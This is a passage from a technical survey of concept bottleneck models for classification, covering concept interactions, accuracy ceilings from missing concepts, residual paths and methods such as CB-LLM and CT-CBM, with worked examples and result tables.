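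*CHOQOLATE* (2026) uses Choquet integrals for image classification, which assign weights to sets of concepts. Suppose food alone has a weight of 0.4, service alone 0.3, and the two together 1. If a restaurant scores 0.9 for food and 0.2 for service, the 0.2 that both scores share is weighted by 1 and the remaining 0.7 of the food score by 0.4, giving 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. Two scores of 0.55 have the same total but give 0.55, so this method gives a higher result to restaurants that are good at both. A standard Choquet integral never falls when a score rises, so on its own it could not represent the sarcasm example, where more praise sometimes makes a text more negative.

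### Graphs of related concepts

Some designs connect the concepts in a graph, which is different from having them interact in the prediction head. In the example, praise and sarcasm are statistically independent because all four combinations are equally common, yet the label depends entirely on their combination. Food and service scores, by contrast, may rise and fall together even when the rating is simply their sum. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models statistical dependence between concepts in images, so correcting one concept also updates the estimated probabilities of the others.

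*Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng et al., 2025) introduces Graph CBM, which learns a connection strength for every pair of concepts and uses the resulting graph to update the concept scores. Suppose food has a score of 0.9, service has a score of 0.2, and their connection strength is 0.25. After adding a self-connection of 1 to each concept and normalising, each new score is 80% the concept's own score and 20% the other's. Food becomes 0.76 and service 0.34, before a nonlinear step. The model applies this update three times and passes the result to a small neural network that predicts the class. The final "service" score therefore partly reflects food.

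*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes CREAM, a model in which the designer specifies the graph. One table lists the permitted connections between concepts, and another lists those from concepts to classes. For pictures of clothing, "clothes" may influence "tops", and "tops" may influence the class "T-shirt", but a shoe concept may not. The final layer is usually a weighted sum with most of its weights fixed at zero. This makes the route to a prediction easier to follow, but a weighted sum still can't represent the sarcasm example unless an earlier concept combines praise and sarcasm.

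*Improving Interpretability via Explicit Word Interaction Graph Layer* (Sekhon, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced WIGRAPH as a layer that learns which pairs of words in the vocabulary should interact. The layer sits just after a classifier's word vectors. For each word, it averages the vectors of the connected words in the same text, applies a nonlinear function to the average, and adds the result to the word's own vector. If "refreshingly" and "different" are connected, each changes the other's vector before the rest of the encoder processes them. Sekhon and colleagues also built a version for bird photographs, in which the graph connects concepts with each other and with the image.

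### A language model as the prediction head

*Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a language model. An ordinary bottleneck first scores the concepts in an image, and its head proposes several likely classes. A frozen language model then receives the names of the detected concepts, examples from each proposed class and, optionally, a description of each class's typical features. It picks a class and writes an analysis. A user can correct a concept in conversation or mention one that was not on the list, such as a feather that curves forward from a bird's head.

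Chat-CBM is roughly the reverse of a Text Bottleneck Model, in which GPT-4 measures the concepts and a linear head combines them. Renaming a concept doesn't change a linear head's prediction, but Chat-CBM's language model takes the concept names as input, so a misleading name can change the prediction. The language model's own knowledge of birds can also affect it. The written analysis doesn't break the prediction down into contributions that add up, though it may sound reasonable.

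### What the image experiments found

The table lists results for these designs, in per cent. All the results come from images. The baselines differ, so the table can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Data | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept products (Lin and colleagues) | Fetal ultrasound, average over classes | 65.1 | 66.5 |
| Pairwise polynomial head (Dubey and colleagues) | Bird photographs, 200 species | 74.5 | 77.9 |
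| Pairwise polynomial head | Bird photographs, 1,486 species | 39.3 | 46.1 |
| Graph CBM (Xu and colleagues) | Bird photographs, human concept labels | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Graph CBM | Flowers, no concept labels | 79.0 | 89.3 |
| CREAM, concepts only (Kalampalikis and colleagues) | Bird photographs | 73.8 | 71.1 |
| CREAM, concepts only | Faces, smiling or not | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| WIGRAPH (Sekhon and colleagues) | Bird photographs, after concept corrections | 89.4 | 95.7 |
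| Chat-CBM (He and colleagues) | Bird photographs | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| Chat-CBM | Animals | 92.3 | 96.4 |

Dubey and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for interactions, because they kept the concept predictions the same and changed only the head. On the 200 bird species, a head with a separate weight for every pair of concepts reached 76.2% accuracy, and a factorised version reached 77.9%. Adding interactions of three concepts lowered this slightly, to 77.4%. On that dataset, pairs seem to add a few points of accuracy and larger groups little more.

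The other gains are harder to attribute. Lin and colleagues' baseline also had a neural network as its head, which could learn products of concepts without being given them. Their 1.4-point gain is also no larger than the variation between data splits. Graph CBM ends in a small neural network, whereas the label-free baselines have linear heads. Xu and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to the graph, and found that a graph based on 50 related pairs suggested by ChatGPT worked about as well as the learned one (77.7% and 77.1% on birds). On the bird photographs with human concept labels, however, the measure of concept quality fell from 70.4 to 68.3 as label accuracy rose. WIGRAPH's concept graph includes the image, so concept interactions may not account for its whole gain.

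### How much of this carries over to text

There is little evidence from text. WIGRAPH was tested on six text datasets, but it models interactions between words rather than concepts. With BERT, its layer added 0.4 points on SST2, 0.7 on AG News and nothing on a dataset of questions. A competing layer that selects important words without modelling interactions scored 94.2% on AG News, against WIGRAPH's 92.7%. Dubey and colleagues' only text experiment also used words, with the frequencies of 146,016 words in newsgroup posts as inputs. Accuracy rose from 82.4% with a linear model to 84.7% with pairs. A good encoder will have accounted for many important word pairs, such as "not good", before it scores a concept, so neither result is much evidence about how concepts should be combined.

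The most relevant comparison is in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), which tests several heads on restaurant reviews from CEBaB, Italian comments from MultiEmotions-IT, and drug reviews. The paper also introduces a new head, called LICEM in the journal version, *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025).

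LICEM gives each concept a score ĉⱼ and an embedding, which is a vector that holds more information about the text than the score does. Small networks use the embeddings to compute the weights and the constant of a sum for that particular text:

oₖ = b̂ₖ + Σⱼ ŵₖⱼĉⱼ.

Each weight lies between −1 and 1. The weight of "praise" could be +1 for sincere praise and −1 for sarcastic praise. When the praise score is zero, this weight has no effect, so the constant would have to distinguish sincere from sarcastic blame. LICEM could classify all four cases without a sarcasm concept if the embeddings encoded the sarcasm. The explanation would correctly show that praise had a negative weight, but not that sarcasm was the reason.

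The table shows accuracy in per cent and includes the standard deviation over five runs where it exceeds four points. These models learned the concepts from human labels.

| Head | CEBaB | MultiEmotions-IT | Drug reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, weighted sum | 71.4 ± 9.7 | 42.7 ± 7.0 | 34.6 ± 10.1 |
| Scores, neural network | 78.4 ± 9.3 | 45.4 ± 8.2 | 45.4 ± 4.9 |
| Scores, decision tree | 77.2 | 65.0 | 47.2 |
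| Scores, many combined trees | 83.0 | 69.0 | 55.0 |
| Embeddings, LICEM | 89.3 | 73.3 | 63.3 |
| Embeddings, rule for each text | 87.2 | 76.3 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary classifier, no concepts | 88.8 | 75.7 | 63.7 |

Combined trees beat the weighted sum by 12 to 26 points, but interactions between concepts may not explain the gap. Trees can represent interactions and respond to thresholds in a single score, and a weighted sum can do neither. The large variation between runs also suggests that the weighted sums trained poorly. When a language model supplied the concept labels for MultiEmotions-IT, the gap on the same task shrank from 26 points to about one, with the weighted sum at 68.7% and the combined trees at 69.8%. Tan and colleagues' linear bottleneck also scored only 1.5 points below ordinary BERT on CEBaB's star ratings, which would be surprising if restaurant ratings depended heavily on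 interactions.

LICEM performs close to the ordinary classifier on all three datasets, which is useful for anyone who wants a readable sum for each text. But the gain may not come from combining named concepts, because the embeddings give other information to the weights and the constant term. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* notes that embeddings raise accuracy but lack a clear meaning. On unfamiliar kinds of data, interventions also work less well with embeddings than with plain scores, a weakness that *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce.

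When rules and weights change from text to text, a reader can't use the explanation of one prediction to work out what the model would predict for another text. In one CEBaB review, a diner praised the food but felt rushed. The rule-based model predicted a positive rating from "good food and not good service", which, read as a general rule, would make poor service a condition for a good rating. LICEM's explanation for the same review listed only good food, with a weight of +1.

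Other work on text offers only suggestive evidence about interactions between concepts. *CLMN* (2025) applies fuzzy-logic rules to language models, using the same formulas for "and" and "or" as above. Interactions are also one possible reason for the Text Bottleneck Model's poor result on fake news. None of this work compares a weighted sum of concept scores on text with the same sum plus terms for pairs of concepts.

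CEBaB would allow a comparison between a head that takes a weighted sum of the concepts and one that also includes their pairwise interactions. Each of its four aspects has three possible labels, so the weighted sum needs eight yes-or-no inputs, and pairing the aspects adds 24 products. Fitting both heads on the human aspect labels instead of predicted scores would rule out differences in how well the encoder learned the concepts or in what other information the scores contain. Any improvement on new reviews would then have to come from the interactions.

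## How much accuracy a bottleneck can lose

A bottleneck may be less accurate than an ordinary classifier for four reasons. Its prediction head may be unable to represent interactions. The concept list may leave out something that matters for the label, as it would have in the previous section's example if it hadn't included sarcasm. The concept layer may score a concept wrongly. And a short list of scores may have too few dimensions to distinguish many possible outputs. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, a better encoder helps if the model scores slow service as good, but not if service isn't on the list.

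### The ceiling from missing concepts

Suppose the concept layer makes no mistakes, so the head always receives the true concept values c. Any head then amounts to a rule f that assigns a label to each combination of values, and its accuracy is

Σ_c P(c) P(y = f(c) | c) ≤ Σ_c P(c) max_k P(y = k | c).

No head can do better than predict the most common label for each combination of concepts, so the right-hand side is an upper bound on the accuracy of every head. In the following example, the concepts are hard and the four combinations are equally common.

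| Food | Service | Chance of a positive label | Best guess | Accuracy of that guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 0.95 | Positive | 0.95 |
| Good | Bad | 0.60 | Positive | 0.60 |
| Bad | Good | 0.40 | Negative | 0.60 |
| Bad | Bad | 0.05 | Negative | 0.95 |

The best accuracy the bottleneck can reach is the average of the last column, 77.5%, however good the encoder is. An ordinary classifier given the same reviews could reach 100% if the rest of the text determines the label. The head doesn't cause this loss, because the best rule is to follow the food score, which a weighted sum can do.

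Errors in the concept layer reduce accuracy further. If its food prediction were wrong in a random 10% of reviews, accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 77.5% + 0.1 × 22.5% = 72%.

Adding a concept raises the ceiling only if it changes the best guess for some reviews. Suppose that half of the reviews with good food and bad service mention fair prices, and that 90% of those are positive, compared with 30% of the other half. Adding price to the list then raises the best accuracy for this combination from 60% to 80%. If price also splits the reviews with bad food and good service into halves that are 70% and 10% positive, the overall ceiling rises to 87.5%. But a concept that splits the reviews in the top row, which are 95% positive, into groups that are 100% and 90% positive doesn't raise the ceiling, because "positive" remains the best guess for both groups.

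The accuracy ceiling holds for hard scores that match the true concepts. A classifier that uses soft scores can exceed it, because the difference between 0.62 and 0.71 may carry information about the text that isn't part of the concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes this happening with an incomplete concept set when joint training gave concept errors little weight.

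Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how accurately the concepts alone can identify species in the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. They trained classifiers on only the attributes that annotators had recorded for each photograph, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. The reported accuracy of widely used bottlenecks is more than 70%, a gap too large to ignore even though 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling. Only one annotator labelled each photograph, and an image may show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no label loses.

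The ceiling also depends on which labels are treated as correct. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes by majority vote. Saralajew and colleagues found that these majority labels match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Each species has a unique combination of majority labels, so a lookup table could identify every species from them, which makes the ceiling 100%.

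### When a hidden concept works against the known ones

A missing concept does less damage if the known concepts partly stand in for it, and more if they pull in the opposite direction. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, derived a formula for this. They assume that concepts follow a normal distribution and that the label is positive when a weighted sum of known concepts, hidden concepts and noise is above zero. The best accuracy from the known concepts is then

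½ + (1/π) arctan √(S/N), with S = T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃.

S is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts can predict, and N is the variance of the rest. T₁ comes from the known concepts. T₂ measures whether the hidden concepts reinforce or oppose the known ones, and T₃ is the variation in the hidden concepts that the known concepts can predict because the two are correlated. Parisini and colleagues call T₁ the known knowns, T₂ and T₃ the known unknowns, and the hidden variation in N the unknown unknowns.

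Let food quality be the only known concept and affordability the only hidden one, both with weight 1. Food quality has variance 1. Affordability equals β times food quality plus an independent part with variance 1, and there is no other noise. Then T₁ = 1, T₂ = β, T₃ = β² and N = 1.

| β | S | Best accuracy from food alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25 | 81.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 75.0% |
| −0.5 | 1 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 64.8% |

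In the last row, restaurants with better food tend to be expensive, so a high food score is partly a sign of high prices, which lower the rating. The model does ten points worse than when food quality and price are unrelated, although the food score is just as accurate.

Concept frustration occurs when a hidden concept's correlations with two known concepts contradict the correlation between those two. In a set of news headlines, for example, positive and negative sentiment vary inversely, but the intensity of sentiment rises with both. On 600 synthetic datasets, bottlenecks were less accurate with frustration than without it. An ordinary network was equally accurate whether the hidden concepts contradicted or reinforced the known correlations, so the task itself had not become harder.

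The pattern need not lower accuracy, however. If the hidden concept counts against the label instead of for it, T₂ changes sign while all the correlations stay the same. Parisini and colleagues' test on the headlines doesn't show whether the pattern lowers accuracy. Adding intensity as a third concept reduced their measure of frustration, but that measure describes the geometry of the learned concepts, not accuracy.

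### Separating the causes in a controlled test

With real data, nobody knows the true rule that connects concepts to labels, so the causes of lost accuracy are hard to tell apart. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on eight body features through a known formula. One bottleneck had every feature except the elbows as a concept. The first two rows below follow from the formula, and the other two are measurements.

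| What the prediction rests on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All eight features, best possible rule | 99.1 |
| Seven concepts with true values, best possible rule | 93.0 |
| Seven concepts, trained model, after correction of the scores | 92.0 |
| Seven concepts, trained model, scores taken from the picture | 84.5 |

The missing elbows thus lowered accuracy by about six points, and errors in the concept scores lowered it by another seven and a half. Flaws in the trained head and any errors that the corrections missed account for only the one remaining point. An ordinary network reached 88% on the same pictures, so the corrections were enough to put the bottleneck ahead of it.

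Another version of the model had a worse concept list, with a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures instead of "pointy feet". In the test, 40% of the robots had other foot shapes, which these concepts could not describe. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still about two points below the ordinary network. The corrected model was right on 92% of the robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others.

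Small errors in the concept scores can also add up. If a document is valid only when m conditions all hold, and the model misjudges each condition independently with probability ε, it will reject a valid document with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^m.

With 27 conditions, an error rate of 1% per condition leads to errors on 24% of valid documents, and a rate of 3% leads to errors on 56%. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar jump on Sudoku boards, which have 27 rows, columns and blocks to check. When the digits were harder to read, each concept was only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. A weighted sum is usually less sensitive to errors than a strict "and", because one wrong score need not change the label.

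### Too few dimensions for the outputs

Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, so a head that receives only their hard scores cannot distinguish more than four classes. Soft scores are more flexible, but a linear head with k of them can only produce logits that are weighted sums of k fixed patterns, plus a constant. A few patterns are enough for four news topics but may not be enough to rank tens of thousands of words.

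*VLG-CBM* (2024) contains a theorem about how quickly this limitation disappears. It takes a linear classifier on a hidden representation of d numbers and tries to approximate it using k concept directions chosen at random. The upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to

1 − k/d.

For BERT, with d = 768, the bound falls by a quarter with 192 random directions and reaches zero with 768. Directions chosen for the task can do far better, since a linear classifier with two classes needs only one direction, its logit. The theorem also means that a long enough list of arbitrary directions loses no accuracy, so high accuracy with many concepts is weak evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

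### CB-LLM with and without its correction

CB-LLM has between 208 and 476 concepts for at most 14 classes, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely to limit its accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy that Sun and colleagues report with RoBERTa as the encoder.

| Model | SST2 | Yelp Polarity | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without correction | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
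| CB-LLM with correction | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

Without the correction, the bottleneck loses between 0.9 and 5.0 points. The 0.9-point loss, on DBpedia, is small but doubles the error rate there, from 0.8% to 1.7%. With the correction, the bottleneck comes within 0.6 points of RoBERTa on every dataset and is slightly ahead on two.

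Sun and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the correction repairs wrong concept labels. But the correction also uses the class label, so one could infer the class of every text from a concept layer that reproduced the corrected scores perfectly, much as one can infer a bird's species from the majority labels. That the corrected model nearly matches RoBERTa is useful to anyone who wants an accurate classifier. The uncorrected row is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost by predicting from the concepts themselves, although its soft scores may also carry extra information.

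### Gated Concept Adapters on four tasks

Ranjbar and colleagues compared their adapters with ordinary models on more varied tasks. The toxicity experiment used ModernBERT and more than 1.4 million training comments from Civil Comments, with one main label and several specific ones, such as threats and insults. In the last task, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen had to fill in a missing verb or auxiliary verb from its whole vocabulary. Micro-F1, unlike macro-F1, pools all the decisions, so frequent labels dominate the score.

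| Task and measure | Ordinary model | With concept adapters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 0.948 | 0.944 | −0.004 |
| Toxicity, F1 for the main label | 0.716 | 0.708 | −0.008 |
| Toxicity, macro-F1 for six labels | 0.594 | 0.579 | −0.016 |
| GoEmotions, micro-F1 | 0.603 | 0.570 | −0.033 |
| GoEmotions, macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 | −0.064 |
| Missing verb, correct first guess | 0.527 | 0.508 | −0.019 |
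| Missing verb, correct word in top ten | 0.868 | 0.809 | −0.059 |

A bottleneck loses little accuracy when there are few, clearly distinct classes, and more when labels are rare or the output can be almost any word. These tasks also differ in their encoders, amount of training data and number of concept dimensions, so comparing them can't show why the loss varies. Comparisons within a single task are more informative.

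On GoEmotions, the loss depends strongly on how common an emotion is. The next table shows the average difference in F1 from ordinary RoBERTa. The last column is for a second version of the model, for which Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa as usual, then froze it and trained only the adapters and the head.

| Test examples per label | Labels | Trained together | Started from a fine-tuned encoder |
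|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 8 | −0.124 | −0.049 |
| 100–249 | 12 | −0.046 | −0.001 |
| 250–499 | 6 | −0.033 | +0.002 |
| 500 or more | 2 | −0.029 | −0.002 |

When the encoder and adapters learn together, the eight rarest labels account for 55% of the total loss in macro-F1. In the second version, they account for nearly all of it. Some of these labels have too few test examples for a reliable estimate ("grief" has six). Rarity doesn't fully explain the losses, since F1 for "embarrassment" (37 examples) fell from 0.492 to 0.290, while F1 for "remorse" (56 examples) fell only from 0.696 to 0.674.

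In the missing-verb task, the concept model's first guess was right 65.6% of the time for auxiliaries, a small set of words such as "is" and "will", and the ordinary model's was right 64.3% of the time, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. For other verbs, the concept model was right 38.8% of the time and the ordinary model 43.4%. The 768 concept values were apparently enough to match the ordinary model in choosing among a few auxiliaries, but not among thousands of other verbs. The larger loss in the top ten fits this explanation, because a good list of alternatives requires more distinctions than a good first guess. Sun and colleagues expected this problem when they adapted CB-LLM to generate text, and added unnamed units alongside the concepts.

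### Why the concept losses are not to blame

The concept losses (the penalties that keep the dimensions sparse and distinct) made almost no difference to macro-F1 on GoEmotions in the comparison described earlier. Ranjbar and colleagues' main results, which include other versions of the model, are consistent with this.

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 0.523 |
| Adapters on all layers, with concept losses | 0.459 |
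| Adapters on all layers, task loss only | 0.451 |
| Adapter on the last layer, with concept losses | 0.459 |
| Adapter on the last layer, task loss only | 0.463 |
| Adapters on all layers, fine-tuned encoder, with concept losses | 0.509 |
| Adapters on all layers, encoder never fine-tuned, with concept losses | 0.380 |

Adapters trained without concept losses lose 0.060 to 0.072 in accuracy, about as much as those trained with them. Most of the drop must therefore come from the narrow path to the prediction or from how the model learns to use it. Missing concepts, in the sense of the ceiling argument, can't explain the drop, because these models have no fixed list of concepts and their scores are soft.

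The model that scores 0.509 also predicts through adapters and concept dimensions, yet it recovers nearly four fifths of the loss. Such a path can evidently carry most of what RoBERTa needs for its predictions, so the lower score from joint training seems to come from how the model learns rather than from the width of the path. Rare emotions may provide too few examples to train new adapters and adjust the encoder at the same time.

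This comparison is weakened by the two rounds of training that the model with the fine-tuned encoder went through. Continuing to train all of that model's parameters together would help show whether joint training leads to a worse solution or just needs a better starting point. The score of 0.509 also doesn't necessarily indicate good interpretability. The encoder had already learned to separate the emotions without a bottleneck, and the prediction draws mainly on the last layers, so some concept dimensions may do little more than repeat the encoder's classification.

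### When a bottleneck loses nothing

A bottleneck can be more accurate than an ordinary model. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues measured a root mean square error of 0.418 grades for the joint and sequential bottlenecks and 0.441 for a standard network. The sequential bottleneck needed about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. Radiologists use the bottleneck's concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters.

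Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which the label depends only on the concepts and all the relationships are linear. With k concepts, d input numbers, and noise variances σ_C² for the concepts and σ_Y² for the label, they compared the extra error that each model has because its training data are limited. As the training set grows, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's extra error to the standard model's is at most

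((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs and the label is four times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.28. Accurate concept labels then provide information that the noisy class labels don't. The analysis assumes that no concepts are missing, so it describes the most favourable case.

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* reports that concept-based models clearly beat a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder, on four of five datasets of hate speech and replies to it. However, the concept scores came from a large language model, which may contain information about hate speech that the smaller encoder lacks. A large version of XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned in the usual way, still had the best average over the five datasets.

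## Adding concepts or an unexplained path to recover accuracy

If a concept list leaves out something important, the designer can add concepts or let information from the text reach the label by another route. In the restaurant example, food, service and price gave a logit of 0.55, so the model classified the review as positive. Suppose the reviewer also mentions being ill the next day, which none of the three concepts covers, and the true label is negative. The designer could add the concept "illness after the meal". With a score of 1 and a weight of −3, it lowers the logit to −2.45 and corrects the prediction. Alternatively, the designer could add a residual path, which connects the hidden representation to the label without passing through the concepts. If this path contributes −3, the logit is also −2.45, but the −3 can only appear in the explanation as "other".

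The extra concept makes the explanation longer, requires labels for the training texts, and may be predicted incorrectly. The residual path needs no labels, but it contributes the most to this prediction, and its contribution has no stated meaning.

In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) present CT-CBM, which adds concepts step by step, uses an unexplained residual path to judge when there are enough, and then removes the path.

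### Building and ranking a concept bank

CT-CBM starts from a fine-tuned classifier and keeps its encoder fixed. It needs no human concept labels, because a small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, lists the main topics of each text in a few words. A clustering algorithm then groups similar topics by their sentence embeddings. In film synopses, for example, "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" share a cluster, which the language model names "supernatural entities" based on the 15 topics nearest the cluster's centre. Each cluster becomes a candidate concept, which is either present in a text or absent. The AG News candidates include "Financial terms related to money" and "Acronyms and initials".

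This takes one request per text. Asking about each concept separately, as C3M does, would take 164,000 requests in the main comparison, which uses 4,000 AG News training texts and 41 concepts.

CT-CBM next gives each concept c a direction in the space of hidden representations:

v_c = (mean of h over texts with c) − (mean of h over texts without c).

It ranks concepts by the product of their importance and detectability. To measure importance, it applies integrated gradients to the hidden representation h, which gives a vector a(x) of how much each number in h contributes to the logit of the true class. The importance of a concept c is the average of |v_c · a(x)| over the training texts. Its detectability is the F1 score of a rule that counts c as present when v_c · h is above its median on held-out texts.

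Suppose h has only two numbers, which average (0.8, 0.1) in texts about money and (0.2, 0.3) in other texts. The direction is then (0.6, −0.2). For a text with a(x) = (0.5, 0.2), the importance is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. If the average importance is also 0.26 and the rule has an F1 of 0.7, the concept's score is 0.26 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18.

Placing the threshold at the median favours common concepts, because the rule always predicts that half of the texts contain the concept. If a share p of the texts really contain it, with p at most one half, the highest possible F1 is

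2p/(p + 0.5).

This is 0.75 for a concept that appears in 30% of texts but only 0.18 for one that appears in 5%, so a rare concept such as illness after a meal would rank low even if its direction separated the texts perfectly.

To avoid near-duplicates, CT-CBM groups concepts that tend to occur in the same texts and picks the best-scoring ones from different groups. At least 99% of the training texts must contain at least one concept from the first list. Every later round adds one concept per group.

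### Using the residual path to decide when to stop

In each round, Bhan and colleagues train one model that predicts from the concepts alone and another that also has a residual path. With ĉ(h) for the concept scores, the logits of the second model are

o = Wĉ(h) + Rh,

plus constants. The concept layer, the head and the residual path learn jointly, with λ at 0.5.

For BERT and AG News, the matrix R has 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, as many as an ordinary prediction head. Since the encoder has already learned the task, R could in principle reproduce the original classifier without using any concepts. Only a light penalty on large weights discourages this. In the settings that Bhan and colleagues list, the penalty on squared weights is about 50 times larger for W than for R, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the two matrices multiply inputs on different scales.

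The search stops when the model without the residual path reaches 95% of the accuracy of the model with it. If the model with the path is right on 91% of texts, the model without it must be right on at least 86.5%. Bhan and colleagues call the concept list complete at this point, though their definition of the word is looser than Yeh and colleagues'. They then discard the residual path, so the finished model predicts from concept scores alone.

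### Twelve concepts against 41

The table shows the results with BERT. LEDGAR contains provisions from contracts, and the movie dataset contains synopses labelled by genre. Each pair of figures gives label accuracy and the F1 score for detecting concepts, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts (C3M and CB-LLM) | Concepts (CT-CBM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
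| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 / 68.8 | 90.0 / 56.0 | 90.6 / 74.5 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 / 79.5 | 99.3 / 56.0 | 99.5 / 92.9 | 63 | 18 |
| LEDGAR | 95.6 | 97.0 / 64.7 | 95.1 / 47.7 | 96.1 / 80.2 | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 / 53.5 | 57.9 / 29.2 | 56.7 / 62.3 | 57 | 15 |
| Movie genres | 91.7 | 91.6 / 68.7 | 91.4 / 29.8 | 92.7 / 84.5 | 68 | 14 |

On AG News, CT-CBM loses 0.4 points of accuracy with 12 concepts, few enough that a reader could review them all. The medical abstracts are the exception, with a loss of six points. A longer list might not have helped there, since C3M had the same accuracy with 57 concepts as CT-CBM had with 15.

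The F1 scores are harder to compare. CB-LLM's concept scores are continuous, so Bhan and colleagues had to convert them to yes or no before computing F1. The result depends on the threshold used, and CB-LLM was never trained on the yes-or-no labels. Its low F1 is therefore weak evidence that it detects concepts badly.

CT-CBM leads C3M partly because each model's F1 covers only its own concepts. CT-CBM selected its 12 partly because they were easy to detect, whereas C3M had to detect all 41. Both models in the table used concept labels made with C3M's procedure, with Gemma in place of ChatGPT. With CT-CBM's own concept bank, which takes fewer resources to build, CT-CBM's F1 on AG News was 52.1, slightly below the 54.8 that C3M reached with all 100 of the bank's concepts. When Bhan and colleagues pooled the two banks, CT-CBM again selected 12 concepts and reached 80.8, while C3M scored 56.2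 on all 141. A larger pool evidently offers more concepts that are easy to detect. Selecting them still helps readers, because 12 reliable concept scores are more useful than 141 unreliable ones.

Bhan and colleagues also replaced the importance values with random numbers and repeated the search ten times. On AG News, this made almost no difference. Average accuracy was 90.5%, F1 was 73.9, and the lists had 13.5 concepts on average. On DBpedia and the movie genres, accuracy fell by at most a point, but F1 fell by 14.3 and 12.6 points. Importance scores can thus improve concept detection, but accuracy hardly depends on which concepts the method picks. This is plausible because the encoder has already learned to separate the classes. So although 12 concepts are enough to predict the topic, the original classifier may not have relied on those 12.

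### How a residual path can take over

Many designs keep the residual path in the finished model. Accuracy may then be as high as an ordinary classifier's, but training for accuracy alone doesn't favor the concepts over the residual path. In the extreme case, the prediction comes entirely from the residual path, and the concept scores are accurate but have no effect on it.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this reliance by comparing the model's usual prediction with a second one, which keeps the concept scores but replaces the input's residual information with values typical of the training set. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree. In the restaurant example, if the residual path typically contributes nothing, the review that mentions the illness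 counts as a disagreement, because the prediction is negative with the path's actual value and positive with the typical one.

With 1,000 test inputs, the inequality that Debot and Marra use puts the true score within about 4.3 points of the measured one, at 95% confidence. They give a margin of two points, which doesn't follow from their formula. A bigger problem for some text datasets is that the score can be misleadingly high when one class dominates. On Civil Comments, where toxic comments are rare, a model that recognised all of them through its residual path, and would call every comment harmless without that path, would still score 92%.

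Debot and Marra's experiments use only images. In one task, the model adds two handwritten digits, and the digits are the concepts, so the model does not need the residual path. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on it substantially. When training also penalized differences between the two predictions, models with a neural network as the prediction head largely stopped relying on the residual path and stayed accurate. Models with linear heads could be accurate or independent of the residual path, but not both.

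In the sarcasm example, a weighted sum of praise and sarcasm can't produce the right label. A residual path can supply "sincere praise" and "sarcastic blame" as two extra features, which a linear head can then add. Both features depend only on praise and sarcasm, which are already on the list, so a residual path can raise accuracy even when no concept is missing. CT-CBM also has a linear head. If its shortfall came from an interaction, the method would keep adding concepts when it needed an interaction term.

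When a shortfall does come from missing concepts, restraining the residual path with a penalty can lower accuracy, but the loss may be small. On photographs of celebrities, a linear model that predicted whether someone looked young was right 84.94% of the time without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also shifted many of the model's largest weights from unnamed residual units to concepts such as grey hair.

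### Adversarial training in CB-LLM

The residual path in the text-generating version of CB-LLM consists of the unnamed units mentioned earlier. The model uses Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and its concepts are the dataset's classes, such as "sport" and "business" for AG News. A final linear layer predicts the next token from the concept scores and the unnamed units. Sun and colleagues warn that this layer may depend so heavily on the unnamed units that the concepts no longer affect its predictions.

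Their remedy is adversarial training, in which two parts of the model have opposing objectives. A linear classifier tries to identify the concept from the unnamed units, and the usual cross-entropy loss penalises its mistakes. At the same time, the unnamed units learn to make the classifier's probabilities p_k as even as possible by minimising

Σ_k p_k log p_k.

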